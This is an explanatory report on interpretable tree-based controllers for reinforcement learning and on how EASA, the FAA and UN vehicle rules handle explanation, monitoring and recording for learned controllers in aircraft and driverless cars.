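The difficulty is that the usual training method, gradient descent, works by calculating how a tiny change in each number would affect the reward. A tiny change in a yes-or-no threshold usually has no effect at all, so the calculation gives no direction in which to move it. Researchers get around this with soft branches. With two inputs, a soft branch computes

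*y* = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ − *b*)])

and treats *y* as the probability of answering yes. The steepness α determines how sharply the probability rises. Training can adjust every number in this formula, but nobody can read the resulting tree, because every branch mixes all the inputs and the final action blends all the leaves.

ICCT turns each soft branch into a crisp rule in two steps. It first drops every input except the one with the largest weight, then replaces the branch's probability with a definite yes or no. In an example from Paleja and colleagues, the inputs are 2 and 3, the weights are 2 and 1, and *b* and α are both 1. Keeping only the first input gives 2*x*₁ − 1 = 3 and a probability of 0.95. The second step turns that probability into a yes, and the branch becomes the rule "is *x*₁ greater than 0.5?"

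Earlier methods converted soft branches to hard ones only once, after training, and the converted tree could perform much worse. In the researchers' lane-keeping task, one tree's score fell from 465 to −43,526. ICCT converts the branches every time the tree acts during training and treats them as soft only when calculating adjustments to the tree. The finished tree therefore has the same hard branches as the one that received rewards in training.

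Each path ends in a short formula instead of a fixed action, since steering and acceleration can take any value. One path in a tree for landing a spacecraft sets the main engine to 2.1 times the tilt angle plus 0.2 if the left leg is off the ground, the sideways velocity is above −0.07 m/s and the rate of rotation is above zero. A second formula sets the side engines.

Paleja and colleagues tested ICCT on two standard control problems and four driving tasks, with five training runs each. In the ring and figure-eight tasks, the controller drives one car and tries to keep the traffic around it flowing. This table gives average scores for trees with two inputs per formula and for two sizes of neural network, with the number of parameters in brackets:

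| Task | ICCT | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 (29) | 1,000 (121) | 1,000 (67,329) |
| Landing a spacecraft | 258 (101) | 289 (222) | 299 (68,610) |
| Keeping a lane | 459 (125) | 468 (407) | 478 (69,377) |
| Single-lane ring | 121.9 (125) | 121.8 (709) | 121.7 (77,569) |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,280 (205) | 1,240 (3,266) | 1,012 (83,458) |
| Figure-eight | 1,089 (125) | 1,078 (1,021) | 1,104 (73,473) |

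The trees do well, and in most tasks the differences are small. The paper's headline claim, that ICCT outperforms networks by up to 33% with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters, overstates the advantage. The 33% comes from the multi-lane ring and appears to compare the tree with the average of three networks, one of which was tiny and performed badly. Against the medium network, the advantage is about 3%. The size comparison uses the large networks, which most of these tasks did not need.

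More readable trees also scored lower in the landing task, where a score above 200 counts as a success. Trees with one input per formula, the kind the paper prints to show how readable ICCT is, averaged 190. Those with two inputs averaged 258, and those with all eight averaged 301, as good as the large network. This is consistent with Rudin and colleagues, who accept that very small models usually lose some accuracy. A developer still has to decide how long a formula people can follow.

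### Highway simulations, small robots and 34 people

Paleja and colleagues also simulated part of the I-94 motorway in Michigan, where the controller had to join from a ramp and leave at a later exit. In ten test drives, a tree with four leaves and 49 parameters got the highest score, with no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes. The large network had one collision, two hard brakes and three unsafe lane changes. But another four-leaf tree, with only one input per formula, made 30 unsafe lane changes, so a readable controller can still be unsafe. Ten drives are also too few to establish that the best tree is safe.

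The only test on physical machines was a demonstration with 14 small robot cars on a figure-eight track. A tree drove one of them while a screen highlighted the branch in use. The paper reports no measurements from the demonstration. It also doesn't prove any safety property of the driving trees, although it argues that the time needed for such a check grows only in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of inputs.

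In the user study, 34 people worked out a controller's commands by hand from a tree, from the same tree written as a paragraph, or from a small neural network. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were much faster with the tree or the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. A picture of the traffic situation did not help significantly. People got slower and less accurate with repetition, perhaps because they were tired.

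The study is good evidence that trees are easier to calculate, but weaker evidence that people understand them. It did not ask anyone to find a fault or predict a manoeuvre, which developers and testers need to do.

### When a tree is harder to read than a network

VIPER's largest tree controls a simulated running robot called half-cheetah. Its reward of 4,014 is close to its teacher's 4,189, but it has 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can always list the rules behind one action of such a tree, but cannot work through a deep tree themselves. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton had already argued more generally that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree.

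Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, tried to measure how interpretable controllers are without the expense of recruiting people. They trained about 40,000 small controllers, including trees, linear formulas and much smaller networks, to imitate neural networks. They then rewrote each controller as a plain Python program with every calculation spelled out in sequence, and measured the time it took to choose one action and its size in bytes. The time is a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision, and the size is a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program.

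Without the rewriting, controllers of the same type got almost the same measurements regardless of size, because optimised software hides the extra work that larger controllers require.

The results supported Lipton's point. Trees reached decisions faster than networks, because each decision follows only one path through the tree, but a network could perform better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type of controller was best for every task. A small network gave the best balance of performance and simplicity for landing a spacecraft, and a tree did for Pong. This suggests that developers should compare several types for each task rather than assume that a tree will be the most readable.

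An obvious weakness of the measurements is that they ignore meaning. The tree for Ms. Pac-Man that branches on "feature 12" would get the same result if feature 12 had a name that players recognised. Kohler and colleagues point out that their results agree with earlier user studies, but they did not test the measurements on people. Measuring time and size can rule out a controller that is too big to read, but it cannot establish that anyone would understand a small one.

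### Inputs that already have names

All these methods worked with quantities such as speed, tilt or distance to the next car. For Pong, VIPER's teacher used the screen image as input, but the tree used the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. Verma and colleagues left camera-like inputs to future work.

Even when the inputs have names, a controller is harder to keep simple if there are too many of them. Kohler and colleagues found that the number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good controller could be. Some fairly simple controllers could play Pong, which has 20 inputs, but none of their small controllers, including the networks, could reach the target score in Seaquest, which has 180. A camera supplies far more inputs than that, and they have no names.

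Developers can put a neural network in front of the tree to pick objects out of the image. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent work on games relies on such networks. The tree is then readable, but the network that supplies its inputs is not, and checking the tree cannot reveal a recognition failure like the one in Tempe.

For raw images, Rudin and colleagues recommend networks rather than trees, because they doubt that people would find an image classifier interpretable just because it used only a few pixels. They prefer networks with intermediate steps that people can inspect, for example by comparing part of a picture with similar parts of training pictures, and report that such networks match black boxes on difficult benchmarks. But those benchmarks test recognition rather than control, and people can follow only part of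 the calculation. For a car that steers from camera images, the strong version of Rudin's position is still an aim, not an available option.

### Explaining only which actions are unsafe

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, June 2026) keeps the neural network as the controller and explains the shield that restricts it. The shield is a table, calculated in advance, that lists the safe actions in each state, and the network can choose only from those actions.

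Software builds the table from a model of the surroundings and a safety rule by calculating the risk of each action in each state. An action's risk is the probability that the machine will break the rule even if it always takes the safest available action afterwards. A state is safe if every action's risk is below a chosen limit, critical if only some actions' risks are, and dangerous if none are. It is unsafe if the machine has already broken the rule.

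The explanation comes in three trees, which a person can open one after another. In the paper's example, an object is 4 metres ahead and an operator asks why the car may not keep its speed:

- The top tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
- The next tree shows that only braking is allowed, because the distance is under 5 metres.
- The last tree shows the consequences. Keeping the speed would reduce the gap to 2 metres, and from there the car would hit the object within two steps even if it braked.

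Splitting the explanation keeps the trees fairly small. For a three-lane highway where the car can change speed, the shield has 232,216 entries and a single tree for all of it has 555 nodes. The top tree has about 60 and the second-level trees average about 40. For an aircraft taxiing along a centre line, the top tree has 21 nodes and the second-level trees average 6. (The aircraft simulator was not open to the researchers, so they never trained a controller to go with that shield.)

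This answers much of Rudin's objection. The top tree classifies every state in the model correctly, whereas an approximation might be wrong where it matters. The network can also be as large as the task requires, since nobody has to read it. The model might still be wrong. The two-lane highway example has one other vehicle and no randomness, and the shield's guarantee does not cover traffic that behaves differently.

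The small trees also depend on quantities that people supplied, such as whether the car is about to be alongside another vehicle. Rieder and colleagues say that adding another such quantity for certain special cases would shrink the three-lane tree drastically, but finding it takes detailed knowledge of the task. They have not yet tested whether people understand the trees. The trees explain only why the shield blocked an action, so if the network picks a strange action from those the shield allows, a developer has to find the reason some other way.

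## What Europe's aviation regulator asks to have explained

A company that wants to put a learned controller in an aircraft needs a regulator's approval, whether the controller is a readable tree or a network explained after training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs in the EU, asks for explanation as well as testing, monitoring and recording. It asks applicants, the companies seeking approval, to work out who needs an explanation and why, but it does not insist on controllers that people can read.

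### Guidance, special conditions and proposed rules

The most detailed account of these expectations is the second issue of EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning, published in March 2024. It consists largely of numbered objectives, each stating what an applicant should do. Many come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a suggestion for how to meet the objective. EASA says the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", so applicants are not required to follow it.

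EASA can still turn such objectives into requirements for a particular aircraft. Where its existing rules don't cover a new feature, it can issue a special condition that the applicant must meet. It did so in April 2022, after receiving a proposal to build a neural network into an aircraft system. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) states that the rules for small aeroplanes do not deal adequately with explainability, and requires applicants to show compliance with every applicable objective in the concept paper's first issue. EASA's *AI Roadmap 2.0* (2023) confirms that the agency was already using its concept papers this way in certification projects.

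The general rules are further behind. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet answered them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

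EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It adds coverage of reinforcement learning and of systems whose human user is remote or absent. In its announcement, EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) still described the new issue as a proposal, so Issue 2 remains the main guide for applicants.

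### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Suppose a company wants approval for a taxiing assistant. This example is invented, but Issue 2 includes a case study of automatic taxiing with Boeing. A neural network takes images from a camera in the aircraft's nose and steers along the painted centre line at up to 20 knots, while a pilot watches and can take over at any time. Engineers trained the network to imitate recordings of pilots taxiing. Imitation is a form of supervised learning, so Issue 2 covers it. If they had trained the network by trial and error with a reward, the company would have to consult Proposed Issue 3.

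As with the braking network, no weight in the taxiing network corresponds to a particular requirement. EASA mainly asks for learning assurance instead, which is evidence that the company used suitable data, trained the network properly and produced a network that also works on new data.

Aviation engineers usually draw a development project as a V. Down the left side they break the requirements into smaller parts, and up the right side they verify each part and then the whole. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a version with a second V for data and training, which makes the drawing a W. EASA developed it with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software. For the taxiing assistant, the process would go roughly like this:

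1. The company turns the requirements for the aircraft into requirements for the network, such as staying within a metre of the centre line.
2. It collects and labels images, and divides them into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing.
3. It decides which kinds of network to try, how to measure their performance and how to choose between them.
4. It trains and tunes networks until it has picked one.
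5. It runs that network on the test set and passes the failures to the engineers who assess safety.
6. It converts the network to run on the aircraft's own computer.
7. It checks that the converted network is fast enough, fits in memory and is still accurate.
8. Independent reviewers check that the company used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.
9. Engineers verify the whole system in the conventional way.

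Cima and colleagues warn that testing several networks on the final test set can invalidate the guarantees. Suppose the company tests 20 networks on 1,000 images, and each network has a true error rate of 1%. If their mistakes are unrelated, there is about a three-in-four chance that the best of them makes five errors or fewer. The company would then report an error rate of 0.5% or less for a network that is no better than the others.

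The process also depends on the company stating precisely the conditions in which the assistant will work. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 3, reports that EASA calls these declared conditions a "proxy" for traceability. An inspector can at least establish that the aircraft was in conditions the company had declared and tested.

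That is reassuring only if the tests cover those conditions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking each for data and stable behaviour. The paper describes proving complete coverage as a significant engineering hurdle. If the company splits each condition into ten ranges, four conditions produce 10,000 boxes. Ten conditions produce 10 billion, most of which will never contain an image.

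EASA considers explanation impractical without the confidence in performance that learning assurance provides. This seems right for pilots, since a good explanation of a steering command is little help if the network is often wrong, but it is too strict for engineers. The two hospital networks that McDermid and colleagues compared had almost the same accuracy, and only an explanation showed that one relied more on questionable inputs. EASA partly accepts this. It also expects explanation methods to support learning assurance, and it concedes that the W-shaped process may not make a complex network transparent enough. A company would probably alternate between testing and explaining.

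### Explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators

Issue 2 separates explanations for pilots and other end users from those for everyone else, mainly engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. Three objectives set out what an applicant should do for the second group.

In EXP-01, the regulator asks the applicant to list these people, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. In EXP-02, it asks what explanation each of them needs, and suggests strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, detecting bias that remains after training, and helping to show that there is no unintended behaviour as possible purposes. In EXP-03, it asks the applicant to choose and document methods that meet those needs. The methods may explain the network as a whole (global explanation) or a single output (local explanation).

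The third purpose in EXP-02 is hard for an explanation to meet. Engineers can use an explanation to discover that the taxiing network reacts to something it should ignore, but if they find no such reaction, there could still be one. A proof like those for the collision-avoidance networks can rule out a particular behaviour if someone has defined it.

For camera networks, EASA mentions methods such as saliency maps and finding the images that most strongly activate part of the network. It describes the list as illustrative and expects better methods to emerge. If a saliency map highlights a seam of tar beside the painted line, an engineer should edit the seam out of the picture to see whether the steering command changes, which is the kind of test Atrey and colleagues ran on their maps. The map alone could satisfy EXP-03 as written, because EXP-03 requires a documented method but not a check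 of whether the explanation is faithful.

EASA groups engineers and investigators together, although investigators start with only the record of one event. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes EASA's scheme differently, as three kinds of explanation, one of them for governance and maintenance after deployment. That division fits the taxiing assistant better.

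### Confidence and monitoring

The next five objectives are about knowing when to rely on the system:

- EXP-04 asks for an indication of confidence in each output.
- EXP-05 asks for a monitor that checks whether the inputs are within the operational design domain.
- EXP-06 asks for a monitor that checks whether the outputs are within the expected limits of performance.
- EXP-07 asks for a monitor that checks whether the confidence is high enough.
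- EXP-08 asks the applicant to record what these monitors find.

EXP-05 covers both the range of the inputs and their distribution. A check of the ranges alone would miss unusual combinations of conditions. For example, the company may have declared that the assistant works on wet taxiways and in low sun. A wet taxiway at sunset would then pass the range check, even if the training data contain hardly any images of both conditions together.

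A confidence figure can be accurate on average and still mislead. Suppose the network gives 96% confidence to each of 100,000 steering commands, and 96,000 of them turn out to be right. Of the 100,000 commands, 1,000 are for images with a tar seam beside the line, and only 600 of those are right. The network is therefore wrong 40% of the time near seams, even though its confidence there is still 96%.

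EASA counts all this as explainability, and sometimes a monitor does provide an explanation. If the assistant hands back control because fog has reduced visibility below the declared limit, the monitor's output is the reason for the handover, and the network needs no further explanation. But if the assistant steers towards a tar seam with 96% confidence in permitted conditions, every monitor reads normal and none of them explains the steering.

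For most purposes, monitoring is a substitute for explanation. It helps a pilot decide when to stop relying on the assistant, and may be more useful for that than an explanation of how the network works. An engineer who has to repair the network would still need to know about the seam.

### Recording for investigators

In EXP-09, EASA asks applicants to provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. It distinguishes three uses of this data: airlines monitor whether their operations are safe, manufacturers look for signs that real conditions are drifting away from the training data, and official investigators reconstruct accidents. Only accident investigation calls for crash-protected memory on board.

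Under the suggested means of compliance, recording should start before or when the system begins to operate and continue until it stops. The data should let investigators reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs, spot unexpected behaviour relevant to the accident, and see when communication between the system and its user broke down. That may require recording voices, or images of what the user did at a workstation. The applicant should also supply the tools and documents needed to convert the recording into a form people can analyse.

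Investigators in Tempe would have welcomed the last provision, because they depended on Uber for the object labels and predicted paths. But the suggestions cover the inputs and outputs of the whole system, and those labels and paths passed between modules inside it, so an applicant could argue that they do not belong in the recording. EASA could prevent this by also asking for the outputs of every learned component.

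The taxiing network has no labels or predicted paths to record, so investigators would have to replay and alter the recorded images. This works only if the network has not changed since the accident. Under NPA 2025-07, certified systems may not keep learning in operation, as EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, and any update must go through a documented process. This would rule out the Delft autopilot, which kept adjusting its weights in flight. To replay one of its commands, investigators would need the exact weights at that moment as well as the inputs.

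A recording therefore makes an explanation possible but does not provide one.

### What pilots and air traffic controllers need to know

EASA treats explanations for end users as a matter of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. It expects the need to depend on how much the system does by itself:

| Level | Example | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Display that points out other traffic | Nothing beyond existing rules for displays |
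| 1B | Assistant that recommends where to divert | Enough to support the user's own decision |
| 2A | Assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Feedback on what it has decided or done |
| 2B | Virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to negotiate and work towards a shared goal |
| 3A | Several drones under one person on the ground | Enough to decide when to override |
| 3B | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no user |

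The taxiing assistant would probably be at level 2A, since it steers by itself in a fixed role while the pilot supervises. Under EXP-10, the applicant should decide whether and how each relevant output needs explaining. Explanations should be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11) and help the user judge whether a decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12).

EASA suggests several things such an explanation might contain, most of which suit an assistant that recommends diversions better than one that steers. If the assistant recommends landing at Lyon instead of Geneva, it could display its goal (the safest airport within reach), the factors it used and the weight it gave each, and how it traded fuel cost against risk. It could also show the source of its weather data. Two pilots may have weather reports from different sources, and EASA considers it essential that they work from the same one. The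 pilots could check each of these items against what they already know.

EXP-13 concerns how detailed an explanation should be. An experienced pilot may need less detail than a novice, and anyone needs a shorter explanation in an emergency. EXP-14 would let users adjust the level of detail where the system allows it.

EASA's third factor, trust, is more doubtful. EASA reasons that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while those who don't may want more. But a pilot who trusts the assistant too much is the one who most needs reminding that it can mistake a seam for the centre line. EASA warns in its September paper that people may trust a system's outputs too much as well as too little. It would be safer to set the detail according to how reliable the assistant is in the current conditions.

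EXP-15 and EXP-16 deal with when to give explanations, and correct a weakness in the York guidance, which assigned local explanations to users. EASA recognises that what users learn in training helps them interpret a system's behaviour later, and calls this "latent explainability". A pilot who has learned that the assistant slows down before every junction does not need to hear the reason each time.

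During operation, EASA wants the crew to be informed before any action that affects how the flight proceeds. If a system can lower the landing gear, for example, the crew should know before it does so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft performs. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation, so it can come afterwards. An aircraft taxiing at 20 knots and pointing five degrees away from the centre line, for instance, moves three metres sideways in a little over three seconds, so the pilot should take over at once and ask for the reason later.

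Under EXP-17, the applicant should also ensure that each explanation is valid. This objective comes closest to requiring faithfulness, but EASA gives it only one sentence and suggests no means of compliance, while discussing detail and timing at length. A display could meet the other objectives with a clear, brief and prompt message such as "following the centre line" even if the aircraft was following a seam. The company would have to devise its own test of validity, perhaps by removing the line from recorded images and checking whether the steering changed as the message implied.

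The last two objectives also concern monitoring. Under EXP-18, training should include procedures for responding when a monitor reports a problem. Under EXP-19, the system should alert users to unsafe conditions in time for them to act.

### What each person would receive

Suppose that the taxiing assistant enters service and one evening, with the sun low and the taxiway wet, it steers three metres off the centre line along a tar seam. No monitor gives a warning, and the pilot takes over. If the company had met the objectives in Issue 2, the people involved would have roughly the following:

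| Who | What they would receive | What they would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Saliency maps and other studies of the network, and its failures in testing | Whether seams cause wrong commands |
| Certifier | The declared conditions, evidence that the data cover them, test results, and the explanation methods chosen for each group | Whether some untested combination of conditions misleads the network |
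| Investigator | Images, commands, confidence figures and monitor outputs in order, the pilot's actions, and tools for reading them | Why the network followed the seam |
| Pilot | Training on what the assistant does, notice of its next turn, warnings from the monitors, and more detail on request | Whether the steering is correct when there is no warning |

Much of what the certifier gets shows how well the assistant performs but doesn't explain its behavior. The investigator gets a good record but still has to run the experiment with edited images. The pilot would benefit most from learning in training that the assistant may follow seams on wet taxiways in low sun. The company can teach this only if its engineers have already discovered it, so the pilot's explanation is limited to what the engineers know.

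Some pilots want stricter rules. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for uses such as flight and air traffic control if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this standard would exclude the taxiing network however well it performed, which is close to Rudin's position. EASA would accept the network if the company could supply enough other evidence. EASA's approach is more workable for a camera-based system, because nobody can yet offer a readable controller that steers from raw images. But the association has reason to worry, because EASA's objectives don't guarantee that anyone will be able to explain a particular steering command.

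### Systems without a pilot

In EASA's table, the need for user explanations grows as the system takes on more of the work, then disappears at level 3B, where the risk from a hidden fault may be greatest. At that level, nobody on board could notice that the aircraft was following the wrong line, though engineers, certifiers and investigators would still get explanations, since EASA expects to require these at every level.

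For this case, Proposed Issue 3 describes two arrangements, according to mefby. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system sends an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate automatic system supervises in place of an attentive person. Here monitoring replaces the user's explanation entirely. The remote supervisor of a taxiing aircraft would never receive an alert about the seam, because every monitor reads normal.

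An automatic overseer would need information that the network does not use. It could compare the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the taxiway and intervene if the two differed by more than a metre. This rule is short enough for a certifier to read and verify. Like the shield in Rieder and colleagues' work, which blocks unsafe actions without explaining the network's choices, it would catch the drift without explaining it.

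mefby also reports a proposal to reward systems that make flying safer overall. Such a system could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than its possible failures would normally require, though never where a failure could be catastrophic. In Issue 2, EASA expects the demands for engineering explanations to vary mainly with how critical the system is. If it keeps that link, a company with strong evidence of a safety benefit might have to explain less. This seems defensible if the evidence comes from long service, because then people would have seen how the system behaves. It is riskier if the evidence comes mainly from simulation, where a tar seam may never appear.

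### The draft industry standard and the American approach

EASA's objectives describe what an applicant should achieve, but the applicant also needs an agreed way to achieve it. For conventional software, DO-178C provides one. Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are jointly writing a standard for aviation products that contain machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its target date is 31 December 2026. EASA plans to use this work to help complete its means of compliance.

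The standard could help most with learning assurance, where companies need a common procedure for managing data, training networks and moving them to the aircraft's computer. It is less likely to settle what pilots should be told, because that depends on the cockpit and the task. A company could follow every step of a development procedure and still give its pilots a misleading display.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from principles instead of a list of objectives. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets them out, and slides from the FAA (2024) summarise them: focus on safety, do not personify AI, distinguish learned AI from learning AI, and use existing regulation as far as possible. The rule against personifying AI affects who has to explain what. The roadmap makes the system's designer and developer responsible for meeting requirements,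 "not the AI itself", as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. On this view, the company would still have to justify the design even if the assistant generated a message about its own steering.

Learned AI, such as the taxiing network, stays fixed in operation, while learning AI, such as the Delft autopilot, keeps adapting. The FAA warns that learning AI may adapt in ways that make it less safe than when it was approved. EASA's proposed ban on learning in operation addresses the same danger, so the two regulators largely agree on this point.

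The FAA and EASA differ more on explanation. In a research plan for certifying new technologies, the FAA lists explainability among the things that existing assurance practices do not address. EASA has gone further and written nineteen objectives, though several leave the method open. The FAA prefers to proceed case by case, according to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*. Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA planned to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI early and discuss a route to certification.

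For the taxiing assistant, the American method would let regulators concentrate on what matters for taxiing, such as seams, lighting and the time a pilot needs to take over. But the company would learn what it had to explain only during its discussions with them. Under EASA's method, it could start preparing years earlier, though it might produce documents that meet an objective without helping anyone understand the network.

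According to the FAA's slides, its roadmap applies to onboard software, whereas EASA's concept paper also covers air traffic management. Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* that in November 2026, Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked the FAA for details of safety testing, staff training and oversight for SMART, an AI system for air traffic that the agency is introducing nationwide. EASA's objectives on what to explain to air traffic controllers would apply to a comparable European system, at least as guidance.

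## Approving driverless cars and robots under UN and EU rules

EASA asks aircraft companies to work out who needs an explanation of a learned controller. Regulators of driverless cars have instead concentrated on how safely the vehicle drives and how well its maker manages risk. A car maker can meet most of the new international rules without explaining why its software took a particular action. But from January 2027, EU law on robots and other machinery will require some machines to communicate to the people who work with them what they are about to do and why.

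### Two UN instruments with different legal force

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two instruments on automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that their technical content is largely the same but their legal force differs. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places that approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a broader group that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national law.

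Regulation No. 185 cannot be in force before the end of January 2027. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier starting date, about a month after the vote.

The United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online catalogue of documents on vehicle rules, reports that NHTSA is instead collecting comments until July 2027 for voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and work zones. China is preparing national rules that build on the UN draft and add more detail.

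### What a manufacturer has to prepare

Both instruments cover systems that do all the driving within a declared operational design domain, even if a person has to take over outside it. They cover a car that drives itself on the motorway and hands back control at the exit, but not one that only has adaptive cruise control.

Suppose a company wants approval for a robotaxi that will drive on city streets at up to 50 km/h, day and night but never in snow. The company first needs a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the last car leaves service. Internal and independent auditors must check these procedures periodically. They might ask who decides whether a new software version is safe enough to release, and whether that person also helped write it.

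The central document is the safety case, which sets out claims about the robotaxi, the arguments for them and the evidence behind each argument. The overall claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk. One supporting claim might be that the car gives way to pedestrians at crossings, because it detects them in all lighting conditions in which it is allowed to drive and then brakes in time. The evidence could be detection rates on recorded images and stopping distances from a test track. This structure helps an assessor find gaps, such as a lack of night tests with people pushing bicycles.

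The company gathers the evidence from three kinds of testing:

- In simulation, it can run thousands of dangerous scenes without hurting anyone, but it has to show that the simulator is realistic enough for the results to count.
- On a test track, a real car meets staged hazards, such as a dummy stepping out from behind a van. The company can also use these runs to check the simulator.
- On public roads, the car meets situations that nobody planned, though serious ones are rare.

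The authority then reviews the safety case and may ask for demonstrations or further tests. It has few numbers to check against, as Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. Sidley quotes one requirement that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision". The late changes listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) are mostly to numbering and punctuation, with some to fallback manoeuvres and recorded data, so they did not alter this approach. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the World Forum in March that the instruments rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

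The main benchmark is that the car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that this comparison is insufficient without objective criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes the UK's proposed guidance, under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the benchmark. The manufacturer could compare the car with a model of a human driver or a description of how such a driver behaves.

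These approaches can give different answers. Suppose a child runs out 25 metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h. A model driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² would hit the child at about 22 km/h, so a robotaxi that did the same would match the model. But it would fail if compared with a careful driver, who might already have slowed to 30 km/h because parked vans hid the pavement, and could then have stopped in about 13 metres.

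Consumer Reports also warns that, without independent review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly steps in after a vehicle is on the road. Countries that approve vehicles in advance have less of this problem, but still have some. In September 2026, the UK pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A company could therefore neglect a requirement that assessors have no clear instructions to check.

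### Watching the cars and keeping records

After approval, the company has to monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns. Learning from crashes alone is slow, so regulators are also interested in near misses. The European Commission tested two simple measures of danger, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision if nobody changed speed, on driving records containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving chosen at random, the distance measure would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and the time measure about 83%.

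Such measures could reveal, before anyone is hurt, that a new software release makes cars follow others too closely. They would probably have missed Waymo's school-bus violations, because they detect only the kinds of danger they were designed to measure, and a car can pass a stopped bus illegally with no other vehicle or child nearby.

Consumer Reports wants companies to report how far their cars have driven as well as how often they crash, since a crash count means little without the distance. NHTSA's count of school-bus violations also leaves out the distance driven.

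Both instruments also require a system that stores safety-related records of the automated driving. An amendment drafted in May 2026 required images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), and the working party then adopted a later revision. Seven seconds would have covered the Tempe crash from the moment Uber's software first labelled the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. Manufacturers must also use standard formats and supply information for interpreting the data, Sidley reports.

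However, images would not have replaced the object labels and predicted paths that made the Tempe crash understandable. A new UN group on event data recorders is to draft recorder requirements for automated vehicles. It could ask for such intermediate results wherever the software produces them.

### What the UN rules require about AI and explanation

None of the main provisions listed in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) or described by Sidley requires a manufacturer to explain how its software reaches a decision. The rules also don't mandate a particular technology, so the robotaxi company may use hand-written rules, several networks that pass readable results to each other, or one network that turns images directly into steering.

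The safety case, which sets out why the company believes the car is safe, comes closest to an explanation. An assessor can follow the argument about crossings without knowing why the network brakes for pedestrians. The duty to investigate incidents also gives companies a reason to find causes, though they could fix a fault by retraining the network without learning much about the fault.

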